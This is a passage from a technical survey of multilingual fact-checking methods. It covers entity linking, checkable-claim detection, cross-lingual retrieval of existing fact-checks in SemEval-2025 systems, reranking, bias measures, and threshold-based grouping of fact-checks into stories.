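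Shared names also cause false matches in practice. Rastogi (2025), an entrant in the 2025 competition on finding existing fact-checks, reported in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* that wrong fact-checks sometimes ranked high because they shared common names with the post. This is one entrant's account of one system, and Rastogi doesn't say how often the error occurred. The system compared embeddings and had no entity linking step, so replacing names with identifiers might not solve the problem.

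The risk of a wrong match is probably greatest for people who attract many false stories. A search for a manipulated video of Zelensky could easily return a fact-check of the bunker story. Both stories are false, so the wrong match might produce the right verdict. But a researcher who accepted the match would count two stories as one and misjudge where each had spread.

Training an embedding model on matching claims may help. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) did this with 28,000 pairs of claims about the same facts. After training, the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) rose from 0.42 to 0.52 between similar claims that language models had labelled as different, and fell from 0.22 to 0.20 between matching claims. They didn't separate out the pairs that shared a name, so it is unclear how much the training helps with this error.

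Shared names are safer for choosing which articles to compare than for judging whether they are similar. *Global News Synchrony and Diversity During the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) used shared names to select pairs of articles in ten languages for full comparison, which saved a great deal of computation. It then grouped the articles into events and found that two articles in the same group were more likely to be similar than two that merely shared a name.

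### EX-Claim: using names to find checkable claims

Names can also help at an earlier stage, when a program decides which posts contain a checkable claim. *Entity-aware Cross-lingual Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2025) describes EX-Claim, a model that detects such claims but doesn't judge whether they are true. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga reason that a fact-checker can check whether Keir Starmer, the British prime minister at the time, attended an official event in France, but not whether some unknown person attended a conference in Denmark.

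EX-Claim starts with an embedding of each word from XLM-R, a multilingual text model. Another program finds the names and sorts them into 4 broad types, such as person and place, or 15 finer ones, such as disease and event. mGENRE then tries to link each name to a Wikipedia article. If the link's probability is above about 0.86, EX-Claim marks the name as popular. For each word it combines the two kinds of information:

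h = P_w · w + P_e · e

Here w is the word's embedding, and e is an embedding of its type and popularity. P_w and P_e are tables of numbers, learned in training, that convert w and e to the same length so that the model can add them. The model then gives more weight to important words, averages the results and outputs a probability that the text is checkable.

The training data were tweets about Covid-19 in Bulgarian, Dutch, English and Turkish. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga tested the model on three datasets, which cover 27 languages between them:

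- CheckThat! 2022: more Covid-19 tweets, in the four training languages and Arabic.
- Synthetic data: tweets from the same collection, machine-translated into 18 other languages, with 250 tweets per language.
- Kazemi 2021: WhatsApp messages in English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil, on politics as well as Covid-19.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of texts labelled checkable that really are checkable with the share of all checkable texts that the model finds. The maximum is 1. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga calculated F1 for both labels, weighted by how common each label is, and averaged the result across languages.

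| Model | CheckThat! | Synthetic | Kazemi | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, a smaller text model | 0.715 | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.689 |
| Llama 2 7B, after extra training | 0.771 | 0.707 | 0.613 | 0.702 |
| EX-Claim design without names | 0.745 | 0.718 | 0.789 | 0.735 |
| EX-Claim with 15 name types | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.796 | 0.745 |
| EX-Claim with types and links | 0.754 | 0.730 | 0.797 | 0.746 |

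The full EX-Claim beat Llama 2, the best of the six other models overall, by 4.4 points. Entity linking contributed only 0.1 of those points, the name types 1.0 and the rest of the design 3.3. With the 4 broad name types, linking lowered the score by 0.1. Scores varied by almost a point between training runs, so these results are not good evidence that linking helped. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga suggest that most of the names were in Wikipedia anyway, which would make the popularity label redundant. EX-Claim also uses only whether a link exists and discards the identifier, so the results are weak evidence of how useful links are for comparing stories.

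The overall lead also hides large differences between languages.

| Language | Best of the six other models | EX-Claim design without names | EX-Claim with types and links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.764 | 0.644 | 0.707 |
| Bengali | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Kannada | 0.579 | 0.628 | 0.676 |
| English (WhatsApp) | 0.769 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Malayalam | 0.790 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Thai | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.715 |
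| German | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Gujarati | 0.669 | 0.771 | 0.751 |

Name information helped most in Ukrainian, Bengali and Kannada. In German, Malayalam and Thai, every version with name information did worse than the version without it. The full model's largest drop was in Gujarati. Each translated language had 250 tweets, so a drop of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The full EX-Claim beat all six other models in only 10 of the 27 languages. Its average is higher mainly because the larger models did so badly in some Indian languages, such as Malayalam, where Mistral 7B scored 0.151. Those larger models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well have closed the gap.

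Name information made the model's mistakes less likely to carry over between languages. When the version without names misclassified a tweet, it gave the same wrong answer for 72 percent of the translated copies, compared with 67 percent for the full version. Right answers carried over about 87 percent of the time for both versions.

EX-Claim missed the claim "These are not photos of a man with an artificial heart", which has no name to link. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga found that well-known events without names were a major cause of missed claims. EX-Claim also wrongly labelled as checkable a joke that the side effects of the Pfizer vaccine included perfect health.

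### Accuracy by language and by how well known the entity is

In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) measured entity linking in five Asian languages. A program has to give the exact title of the matching English Wikipedia article. The test includes pictures, which sometimes supply a missing name. For example, one Japanese text mentions only a "cruise ship", but the picture shows "Diamond Princess" on the hull.

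| Percent correct | Hindi | Indonesian | Japanese | Tamil | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGENRE (2021) | 59.4 | 84.3 | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.7 |
| Cultural Pangea (2025) | 77.0 | 80.6 | 85.8 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| Pangea, 5% of entities with fewest page views | 42.0 | 52.9 | 41.9 | 30.6 | 49.2 |
| Pangea, 5% with fewest Wikipedia languages | 46.4 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Best new system (2026) | 87.0 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 | 88.6 |

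The best new system is a small reasoning model that searches English Wikipedia, reads the results and searches again if necessary. It narrowed the gap between languages to about five points, but it still got only 63.9 percent right among the entities with articles in the fewest languages. Pengpun and colleagues also called an entity rare if it fell in the bottom 5 percent on any of 15 measures, such as page views or the number of facts in Wikidata. The system's error rate was 31.1 percent for rare entities and 8.4 percent for the rest. Some of these errors are variants of the correct title, which count as wrong because the test requires an exact match.

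In 72 percent of the errors, the search never found the right article. In another 23.5 percent, the right answer was among the candidates, but the model didn't select it. Reasoning without search made no significant difference for rare entities, presumably because the model lacked the necessary facts.

Results depend on the choice of test as much as on the language. De Cao and colleagues reported 93.8 percent for mGENRE on names in Tamil news articles, while Pengpun and colleagues reported 68.1 percent for the same method and language. A researcher therefore can't assume that a published figure applies to a new collection of posts.

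### Why links fail

Many people and events in false stories, such as a village official or a woman in a viral video, have no entry. The right answer for them is "no entry", but mGENRE always returns an existing entry, so without a cut-off on its score it may link a local official to a famous namesake. Even with a cut-off, two posts about the same official share no identifier, so the researcher must again compare spellings.

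The usual tests reveal little about how well programs handle names that have no entry to link to. Every entity in the test used by Pengpun and colleagues has an English Wikipedia article, and De Cao and colleagues left out names with no entry from one of their tests. In the news articles they used, 11 percent of the entities had no English Wikipedia page, so a program that links only to English Wikipedia would miss them all. Smaller languages have far fewer pages to link to. In late 2019, Wikipedia had about 6.1 million pages in English, 72,000 in Telugu and 4,100 in Hausa.

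An entry may also exist without a name in the language of the post. *SQuIREL* (2026) proposes a way to score this by adding up the labels and descriptions that a Wikidata entry has in each language. However, the score counts only languages in which at least one entry in the group under study has a label. If a group of Malian politicians had no labels in Bambara, one of Mali's main languages, the score would leave Bambara out.

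A program has to find a name in the text before it can link it, and sometimes it fails to. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) tested this first step with a model adapted to African languages. In Bambara, the model's F1 score was 82.1 out of 100 overall, but 67.2 for names absent from the training data. The lower score is more relevant to new false stories, which often involve people who were unknown a week earlier.

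Different scripts make candidates harder to find. Failed searches accounted for 76.8 percent of the errors of Pengpun and colleagues' best system in Hindi, Tamil and Japanese, compared with 62.5 percent in Indonesian and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet. Two forms of the same script can also cause problems. De Cao and colleagues trained mGENRE on traditional Chinese characters and tested it on simplified ones. A table of candidate names raised its accuracy from 64.6 to 86.6 percent, and about five points of that gain came from adding the simplified and alternative names.

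When several entries share a name, the program has to choose between them from context, and it may choose wrongly. mGENRE linked the name Marko Stojanović to a lawyer instead of the actor, although the Serbian text described him as president of the World Mime Organization. In an Indonesian text, "Kinabalu" meant a parliamentary constituency in Malaysia, but the best system from Pengpun and colleagues linked it to the city of Kota Kinabalu, which came first in its search results.

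Short forms and nicknames are harder still. Japanese newspapers write 米, literally "rice", for the United States. The same system treated it as a surname and searched for "Mi surname", so the country was never a candidate. Some nicknames are deliberately coded. Chinese internet users have called Xi Jinping Winnie the Pooh to get past censors, and a program that links the name to the fictional bear will miss what the post claims about Xi. Adding the nickname to the alias table helps only until people switch to another one, and it may cause posts about the bear to be linked to Xi.

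Many languages also change the ending of a name according to its role in the sentence. In Ukrainian, Zelensky's name is "Зеленський" as the subject but "Зеленського" in "Zelensky's bunker". A program using an alias table that lists only the basic form will miss the other, unless it first removes the ending or has learned to ignore it. Rastogi blames inflection for weak results in Polish and Turkish, where the system's success@10 was 86.4 and 88.4 percent. Inflection is a partial explanation at best, since the system scored 88.2 percent in English, which has little inflection, and the training data contained no Polish or Turkish.

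### Translating before linking

A translate-first approach adds another source of error, because a translated name may no longer match any entry. Conia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, give the example of *Il Giovane Holden*, the Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye*. A literal translation produces "The Young Holden", which is correct English but not the title of any book. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) notes that the Korean title of the film *Night at the Museum* means "The Museum is Alive". A linking program given only the English translation lacks the original spelling that would have led it to the right entry.

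Conia and colleagues ran a competition on translating such names from English into ten languages. They scored each system by the share of names it translated correctly, accepting any valid alternative, and used COMET to measure overall translation quality.

| System | Names correct (%) | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Best system given the correct Wikidata identifier | 89.1 | 94.7 |
| Best system without it | 77.1 | 91.8 |
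| GPT-4o with a search step, without the identifier | 45.3 | 91.7 |

The last two systems have almost the same COMET score, but one gets far more names right, so a good general score is very weak evidence that names were translated correctly. These figures overstate the problem for ordinary text, because Conia and colleagues deliberately chose names that differ from their literal translations, many of them titles of books and films. Names like "France" and "Zelensky" are much easier to translate. The competition also covered only translation from English, while most researchers need translation into English.

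Linking names in the original text before translating it is safer than linking them afterwards. Xu's *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation* describes a system that looks up each name in Wikidata before translating, and it got up to 63 percentage points more names right than systems without this step. But even with the correct identifier, the best system in the competition got about one name in nine wrong, sometimes because it translated a name literally instead of using the one supplied. If the link is wrong, the translation may name the wrong person, which is another reason to keep the original text beside it.

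## Finding an existing fact-check in another language

A Thai fact-checker who receives the Madrid video could get the verdict from any of five existing fact-checks. But they are in Spanish, English and Japanese, so a search for Thai words won't find them. Claim retrieval means searching a collection of fact-checked claims for one that matches a new post, and it is harder when the post and the fact-check are in different languages.

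*Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) describes three situations in which fact-checkers search for existing fact-checks. An organisation may want to reuse its own earlier work, which is usually in one language. It may be dealing with a global story, such as one about Covid-19, where a fact-check in any language would help. Or it may know that a story has already circulated abroad and want the foreign fact-check in particular.

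Fact-checkers want such tools. Pikuliak and colleagues cite several studies of fact-checkers' needs, which list searching existing fact-checks among the tasks worth automating. One of the studies found these tasks especially hard for people working in low-resource languages. Demand is only weak evidence that current tools save fact-checkers time, and the usual tests measure whether the software finds a known match, without observing fact-checkers using it at work.

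### How the search works

Most systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. Embed every fact-checked claim, often together with the headline of the fact-check, and store the resulting lists of numbers. The system does this once.
2. When a post arrives, add any words that software can read in its images, and embed the whole text with the same network.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the post and every stored claim, and sort the claims by score.
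4. Rerank the first 20 to 100 claims with a stronger model. Some systems skip this step.
5. Show the first ten to the user.

The network in step 3 processes the post and the claim separately, so it can easily miss a detail that matters only when the two are compared. A reranker processes them together. One kind, a cross-encoder, scores one claim at a time against the post. Another kind is a large language model that receives the post and the whole shortlist and is instructed to rank the claims.

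Rerankers are too slow to run on every pair of post and claim. The largest test in the 2025 competition had 4,000 posts and 272,447 claims, which makes more than a billion pairs. A shortlist of 50 claims per post cuts that to 200,000, but the reranker can't recover a fact-check that step 3 left off the shortlist.

Developers can also train the embedding network on posts with known matches. For each post, the usual method compares the correct claim with several wrong ones:

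loss = −log( e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + … + e^(s_N/τ)) )

Here s₁ is the post's similarity to the correct claim, s₂ to s_N are its similarities to the wrong ones, and τ is a small constant. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1, the correct claim scores 0.8 and two wrong claims score 0.6 and 0.1. The loss is 0.13. If the first wrong claim scored only 0.2, the loss would be 0.003, and training on that post would barely change the network.

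This is why developers look for "hard negatives", incorrect matches that closely resemble the correct one. In an example from Ramponi and colleagues, a Spanish post about an abortion proposal matches a fact-check in Portuguese. The hard negative is an English claim that also mentions abortion and nine months but concerns a proposal in a different American state.

### Calculating success@10

The formula for success@10 is:

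success@10 = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

N is the number of posts, and x is 1 for a post if the first ten results include a correct fact-check and 0 otherwise. Take five invented posts:

| Post | Positions of its correct fact-checks | x |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 | 1 |
| Turkish | 3 and 40 | 1 |
| Thai | 8 | 1 |
| Hindi | 14 | 0 |
| Polish | 210 | 0 |

Success@10 is 3/5, or 0.60. The Turkish post counts in full, although the search missed one of its two fact-checks. Under recall@10, a stricter measure, that post counts as half and the score is 0.50. The Thai post counts as much as the Spanish one in both measures, although its reader would have to go through seven wrong results first. Success falls to 0.40 with a cut-off of five results, and to 0.20 with only the first result.

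Real systems also score noticeably lower when fewer results are counted. In *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, Lenc, Cífka and colleagues (2025) report that their best model scored 0.775 across languages with ten results and 0.672 with five. The correct fact-check was in the first three results about half the time and came first a little over a quarter of the time, so a fact-checker who looked only at the first result would miss most of what the software finds.

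### Translations and originals in 2023

MultiClaim, a collection that Pikuliak and colleagues published in 2023, was the first large test of claim retrieval across languages. It has about 206,000 fact-checks in 39 languages from 142 organisations, and 28,000 posts in 27 languages. Fact-checkers had linked the posts to fact-checks in 31,305 pairs, and in 4,212 of these the two were in different languages.

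Pikuliak and colleagues compared 15 English embedding models, 5 multilingual ones and BM25, an older method that scores texts by the words they share. None of the methods had extra training for the task. These are some of the success@10 scores:

| Method | Text | Within a language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-T5-Large, an English model | Translations | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| BM25 | Translations | 0.78 | 0.39 |
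| MPNet, a multilingual model | Originals | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| LaBSE, a multilingual model | Originals | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| BM25 | Originals | 0.62 | 0.06 |

When the two texts in a pair were in different languages, the best English model, using translated text, found a match for 56 percent of pairs. The best multilingual model, using the original text, found a match for 22 percent. Much of the difference came from translation, since BM25, which matches words rather than meaning, reached 39 percent on English text. Translation raised the multilingual MPNet from 21 to 41 percent but did not improve LaBSE's result.

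The two columns aren't fully comparable. The within-language search covered only fact-checks in the post's language, while the cross-language search covered the whole collection. Part of the drop from 0.83 to 0.56 may therefore come from the larger number of non-matching claims in the cross-language search.

### SemEval-2025 Task 7

Two years later, translating no longer gave the leading systems an advantage. In SemEval-2025 Task 7, a competition that Peng and colleagues organised, 31 teams submitted test results. One track covered posts and fact-checks in the same language, for ten languages. In the other, systems searched claims in all languages at once, and most correct matches were in a different language from the post. The organisers included some same-language pairs so that teams couldn't improve their scores by discarding every claim in the post's language.

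| System | Text | Within a language | Mixed-language track |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI, the winner | Not described | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| RACAI | Originals | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| TIFIN India | Translations | 0.938 | 0.810 |
| BM25 | Translations | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| E5-Large, without extra training | Originals | 0.859 | 0.637 |
| GTR-T5-Large, without extra training | Translations | 0.730 | 0.705 |

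RACAI and TIFIN India performed almost equally well when the post and the fact-check were in the same language. In the mixed track, RACAI found matches for 57 more of the 4,000 posts than TIFIN India did. That lead is small, especially since over 40 percent of the test pairs linked a Hindi post to an English fact-check. Peng and colleagues call the differences between the two approaches negligible.

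However, the last two rows show that translation still helped when the model had no training for the task. GTR-T5-Large, the best English model of 2023, was well behind E5-Large within a language but ahead of it in the mixed track. So the near-tie at the top probably depended on training as well as on better multilingual models.

Polish and Turkish were in the test but not in the training data. The winner scored 0.926 in Polish and 0.948 in Turkish, both below its average of 0.960, and Peng and colleagues conclude that unseen languages remain a big challenge. The evidence for this is mixed, because the winner also scored 0.926 in Portuguese and 0.916 in English, which were both in the training data.

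The number of claims to search explains some of this. There were 145,287 in English but only 583 in Thai, where the winner scored 0.995. Polish had 8,796, about as many as German, but the winner scored about three points higher in German, which suggests that something besides the number of claims made Polish harder. The missing training data may not be the reason, because Polish was also the lowest-scoring language for E5-Large, which had no extra training in any of the ten languages.

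### TIFIN India: translate first

The best translate-first system with a published description is the one in *TIFIN India at SemEval-2025* (Devadiga, Suneesh and colleagues, 2025). It translated the posts into English with Aya Expanse 8B, a language model small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Stella, an English embedding model, then selected 50 candidate fact-checks for each post, and a much larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reranked them.

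The last step combined Stella's ranking with Qwen's by reciprocal rank fusion:

score = 1 / (k + r₁) + 1 / (k + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are a claim's positions in the two rankings, and k is a constant, usually 60. The method favours claims that both models rank highly. For example, a claim that comes second in both rankings scores 0.0323, slightly more than a claim that comes first in one and fifth in the other (0.0318).

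Within a language, Stella alone scored 0.816, apparently on the Google translations that came with the data. Aya's translations raised the score to 0.884, training Stella with 20 hard negatives per post raised it to 0.922, and reranking and fusion raised it to 0.938. Since the last step added so little, Devadiga and colleagues recommend just translating the posts and training the embedding model. Translating the test posts took 61 minutes and training took 35, both on one consumer graphics card.

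Lenc and colleagues did well with an even simpler method. They ran existing embedding models on the English translations, with no training or reranking, and scored 0.927 within a single language and 0.783 in the mixed track.

Translation errors may also do less damage to the search for a fact-check than to a verdict. If a translation drops "not", the post is still about the same people and events, so the right fact-check may well stay near the top of the results. The error matters more when someone has to decide whether the fact-check applies to the post.

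### RACAI: search the original text

In *RACAI at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, Chivereanu and Tufis (2025) started with bge-multilingual-gemma2, an embedding model built from a large language model, and trained a small set of additional parameters on posts and their matching fact-checks. Their system uses no translations and has no reranking step.

Training helped most across languages. On the development data, which teams used before the final test, it raised success@10 from 0.71 to 0.927 in the mixed track and from 0.85 to 0.955 within a language. The mixed-track score on the final test was only 0.825. Development scores were a poor guide to that test because it had newer posts, a larger collection of claims and a different mix of languages.

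In a separate experiment, Chivereanu and Tufis shortened the stored lists. The model normally produces 3,584 numbers per claim, or about 976 million for the competition's full collection. They trained a version whose first numbers carry most of the information, and kept only the first 64 in each list. This reduced storage by 98 percent and lowered a measure of ranking quality by only 2 percent. A small fact-checking organisation could easily store and search lists of that size.

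They also sorted the system's development errors by hand:

| Type of error | Within a language | Mixed-language track |
|---|---|---|
| The post gave too little information to match | 51.4% | 42.2% |
| Another result fully covered the claim | 27.1% | 24.5% |
| Another result partly covered it | 11.6% | 22.2% |
| The results missed the claim entirely | 10.0% | 11.1% |

The most common problem was that a post lacked the information a non-expert would need to match it to the fact-check, for example because it relied on a picture or video without describing it. In about a quarter of the supposed errors, the system had found a fact-check that would have served just as well, but that the data didn't list as correct. In some of the other errors, it confused similar events from different years, and Chivereanu and Tufis suggest that including dates would help.

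### The same model on both kinds of text

RACAI and TIFIN India used different models, so their scores don't isolate the effect of translation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, tested the same models on the original text, on the translations and on both together, before any training or reranking. The scores are success@10 on development data:

| Model and track | Originals | Translations | Both |
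|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Large, within a language | 0.822 | 0.821 | 0.845 |
| E5-Large-Instruct, within a language | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.842 |
| E5-Large, mixed languages | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.469 |
| E5-Large-Instruct, mixed languages | 0.578 | 0.629 | 0.589 |

Within a language, translating made almost no difference, and using both the original and the translation helped slightly. In the mixed track, translating added five to six points, but using both texts gave a lower score than using the translation alone, possibly because the model rates texts in the same language as more similar even when they are about different things.

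Training can partly overcome that problem. Abootorabi, Ghahramani Kure and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, trained a small network to combine embeddings of the original and the translation. On development data, this scored 0.694 on the mixed track, compared with 0.495 for an untrained model on translations. But their full system scored only 0.489 in the final test, so the development gain is weak evidence that the method works on new posts.

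Translating before searching across languages is still the safer choice for a researcher who can't train a model, though the choice matters much less for one who can.

### When reranking helps

Devadiga and colleagues found reranking barely worth the effort, but they measured its effect only when the post and the fact-check were in the same language. Ramponi and colleagues tested 16 embedding models on original text in 47 languages and found that reranking with a cross-encoder raised success@10 by an average of 5.3 points when the two languages differed. On the full set of pairs, most of them in the same language, the average gain was only 1.4 points, and reranking made the best models' results worse.

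A large language model was a better reranker than the cross-encoder. For E5-Large across languages, the results were:

- 0.632 without training or reranking
- 0.658 after training with random wrong claims
- 0.707 with a cross-encoder
- 0.708 after training with similar wrong claims
- 0.728 with a language model reordering the first 30 results

Using the language model raised the score of the best model overall, bge-multilingual-gemma2, from 0.762 to 0.80. Each such experiment cost about $50, which is cheap for a one-off study but could become expensive for an organisation that searches all day.

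Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their best mixed-track search scored 0.726 on development data, their best single reranker raised this to 0.803, and a vote among several rerankers reached 0.841. Reranking is therefore more likely to be worthwhile across languages, where the first search leaves more room for improvement. But a poor reranker can make results worse. The four smaller rerankers that Devadiga and colleagues tried with Stella lowered the score by 7 to 13 points.

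### Same-language bias

Pikuliak and colleagues measure same-language bias by searching the whole collection and calculating the share of the first ten results that are in the post's language. If six of the ten results for a Spanish post are in Spanish, the figure for that post is 0.6.

BM25 scored 0.69 on the original text, because texts in different languages share few words, and 0.18 on translations. The multilingual models scored 0.16 or 0.17 on the originals. GTR-T5-Large scored slightly higher on translations, at 0.20, even though all the text it searched was in English.

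That last result makes sense if people who write in the same language tend to write about the same places. A Portuguese post about a Brazilian politician should mostly bring up Portuguese fact-checks, since those are most likely to mention him. Some bias can also help with vague posts such as the Bengali one about schools reopening.

Among the embedding models, those with more same-language bias did better across languages. This correlation doesn't show that the bias caused the better results, because a good model may be better at recognising local names and events, which would raise both figures.

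The measure is also hard to interpret without knowing each language's share of the collection. In the competition's test collection, 53 percent of the claims were in English and 0.2 percent in Thai, so a program that picked claims at random would show heavy same-language bias for English posts and almost none for Thai ones. A fairer measure would compare the results with each language's share of the correct fact-checks.

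Bias toward the post's own language does harm when the right fact-check exists only in another language. If a search for the Thai post with the Madrid video filled the first ten places with Thai fact-checks, all ten would be wrong. When a fact-check does exist in the post's language, restricting the search to that language helps because it removes many wrong candidates. Without that restriction, MPNet scored only 0.385 on pairs in the same language, while BM25, which in effect filters by language, scored 0.519.

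### The 2025 study of language and retrieval bias

Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, studied two other kinds of bias. They first tested whether language models judge matches less well in some languages. The study used 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checked claims in 20 languages. In half of the pairs, the post and the claim were in the same language. The claim was relevant to the post in only 16 percent of the pairs. Six open models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, classified each claim as relevant or irrelevant.

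Vykopal and colleagues gave the instructions first in English and then in the language of the post or the claim, and tried four styles of instruction. They scored the answers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant pairs, out of 100. With English instructions, the models averaged 67.2 on pairs in the same language and 61.0 on pairs in different languages. Qwen3 14B did best when instructed to reason step by step, scoring 85.2 on same-language pairs and 78.2 on the others.

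Translating that instruction from English lowered Qwen3 14B's score by 4.8 points when the post and claim were in the same language. When they were in different languages, the score fell by 5.7 points with the instruction in the post's language and by 3.1 points with it in the claim's language. Gemma 3 27B usually scored higher with translated instructions, in one case by almost 11 points, but still scored well below Qwen. English instructions are therefore a reasonable default, but worth testing on each model.

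The second kind, which Vykopal and colleagues call retrieval bias, is a tendency to return certain claims too often, whatever the post is about. They tested two embedding models on 1,239 post-claim pairs. Multilingual E5's most frequent first result was a fragment of web page code, which came first 12 times. A bare link to a Google Drive file came first 5 times. The ten most frequent first results accounted for 56 searches, or less than 5 percent, so the problem looks fairly small at the top of the ranking.

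The problem was not visible in the similarity scores. E5's first results nearly all scored between 0.8 and 1, and the code fragment averaged 0.81. A score that suggests a close match with one model may mean very little with another.

E5 put a correct claim first for 38.8 percent of posts, and somewhere in the first ten for 82.9 percent. Vykopal and colleagues then had language models remove irrelevant claims from the results. The share of posts with a correct claim in first place rose to 63.1 percent with Qwen3 8B and 42.8 percent with Gemma 3 12B, but barely changed with Llama 3.1 8B, at 38.9 percent. They take the improvement as a sign that language models reduce retrieval bias. The study doesn't report how often the overused claims still came up afterwards, so the improvement could also come from better judgement of matches in general.

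### Results from 2026

These systems mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models would probably do better, especially at reranking. The evidence from 2026 comes from related tasks, including one in the CheckThat! 2026 competition in which software has to find the scientific publication behind a claim on social media.

*Scientific Claim-Source Retrieval Revisited* (2026) reports that every search model did best with claims translated into English, worst with the original claims, and in between with both. But the publications being searched were all in English, so translation always put the claim in the same language as its source. A fact-check archive in dozens of languages would need to be translated too.

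Reranking modestly improved search results for English claims. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) gives each search 1 point if the right publication comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on down to 1/5, then averages the points. Reranking with a cross-encoder raised the average from 0.584 to 0.595, and a cross-encoder with extra training raised it to 0.622.

*Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) uses newer language models, including Gemma 4 and Kimi-K2.6, to rerank publications by whether they support the claim rather than by how similar they are to it. Fact-check searches could similarly rank articles by whether they check what the post asserts. That might separate a post that reports looted goods on sale from one that presents the Madrid video as proof.

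*AfrIFact* (2026) tested searches for evidence in ten African languages and English, and found that even the best embedding models could not search across languages. Health documents were harder to find than news or cultural ones. The SemEval test included no sub-Saharan African languages, so a success@10 of 0.86 on that test is weak evidence of how often a Hausa or Yoruba speaker would find an English fact-check.

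## Tracing one false story across many languages

A researcher who wants to know how far a false story travelled has to find all of its versions, while a fact-checker who needs a verdict can stop after finding one matching fact-check. Researchers often find the versions by comparing fact-checks with one another. Fact-checks come with dates, languages and publishers, and they usually stay online after platforms have removed the original posts.

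The usual method has four steps:

1. Embed the claim from every fact-check.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between claims, and link each pair that scores above a threshold.
3. Treat all claims connected by links, directly or through other claims, as one story.
4. List the languages and dates in each group.

A collection of 264,487 fact-checks contains about 35 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one quickly. In step 2, programs therefore use a faster search that compares each claim only with those near it, which may miss a few links.

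### How chaining merges different claims

Step 3 can put two claims in one group even if they have little in common. Here are five invented claims, based on the Madrid video and the story about Zelensky's bunker:

| Claim | Language | Meaning in English |
|---|---|---|
| A | Spanish | A video shows goods looted in France on sale in the street |
| B | English | Goods looted in France are on sale in the street, as a video shows, and on online marketplaces |
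| C | French | Online marketplaces are selling goods looted in France |
| D | English | Zelensky bought a bunker in Canada |
| E | Danish | Zelensky owns a bunker in Canada |

Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.91, B and C 0.89, A and C only 0.72, and D and E 0.93. All other pairs score below 0.3. With a threshold of 0.875, the program links A to B, B to C and D to E, and reports two stories. The first group contains both A, which is false, and C, which may well be true. A map based on this group would show the false story about the video in French, although the only French text doesn't mention a video.

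Raising the threshold to 0.90 would remove C from the group, but raising it to 0.92 would also separate A and B. No threshold is right for every pair. Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, gives the example of "Bolsonaro negotiates border reopening with Uruguay" and "Trump negotiates border reopening with Canada", which share four of their six words but are different claims. It also gives the example of "climate change has never happened so fast", which means nearly the same as a statement that the planet is heating up at record speed but shares hardly any words with it. A threshold low enough to link the climate claims might also link the border claims.

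The threshold does limit how different the two ends of a chain can be. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and a similarity of 0.875 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. If A and B are 29 degrees apart, and so are B and C, then A and C can be up to 58 degrees apart. For a threshold *t*, the lowest possible similarity between the ends of a two-link chain is:

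lowest similarity = 2*t*² − 1

If each link joins two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.875, the texts at either end of a two-link chain can have a similarity as low as 0.53. With three links, the angle between them can reach 87 degrees and the similarity can fall to 0.05, about what one would expect from unrelated texts. These are worst cases, since each link would have to move the wording in the same direction.

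### 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages

In *Lost in translation*, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages. They found that 10.26 percent of claims, or more than 27,000, had been checked more than once. Of these repeated claims, 32.26 percent appeared in more than one language.

The 10.26 percent seems to be a share of fact-checks rather than of distinct stories, since it works out at 27,136 of the 264,487 fact-checks. In the study's 2023 preprint, which used a slightly smaller collection, groups of fact-checks about the same story contained an average of 2.52 fact-checks. If that average also holds for the published data, the 27,136 fact-checks covered about 10,800 stories, and only about 4 percent of all distinct stories had more than one fact-check.

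The share that crossed languages is also based on the languages of fact-checks, not of the posts themselves. Posts with the Madrid video were in 13 languages, but its five fact-checks were in three, so this method would miss most of the languages in which the story circulated. An English fact-check from India may well examine a Hindi post, which the method would count as English. Uneven fact-checking also affects both percentages.

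### Choosing and checking the threshold

In their preprint, Quelle and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.875 for grouping claims. They used LaBSE, which covers at least 109 languages, and tried thresholds up to 0.95. Claims within a group were most alike at 0.95, as expected from the strictest setting. But the average distance between groups was greatest at 0.875, and above that the program began to separate claims that belonged together.

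Modest changes to the threshold have a large effect on the main result. At 0.875, 11.7 percent of the preprint's fact-checks had a match, compared with 32.4 percent at 0.80 and 7.1 percent at 0.90. The 11.7 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

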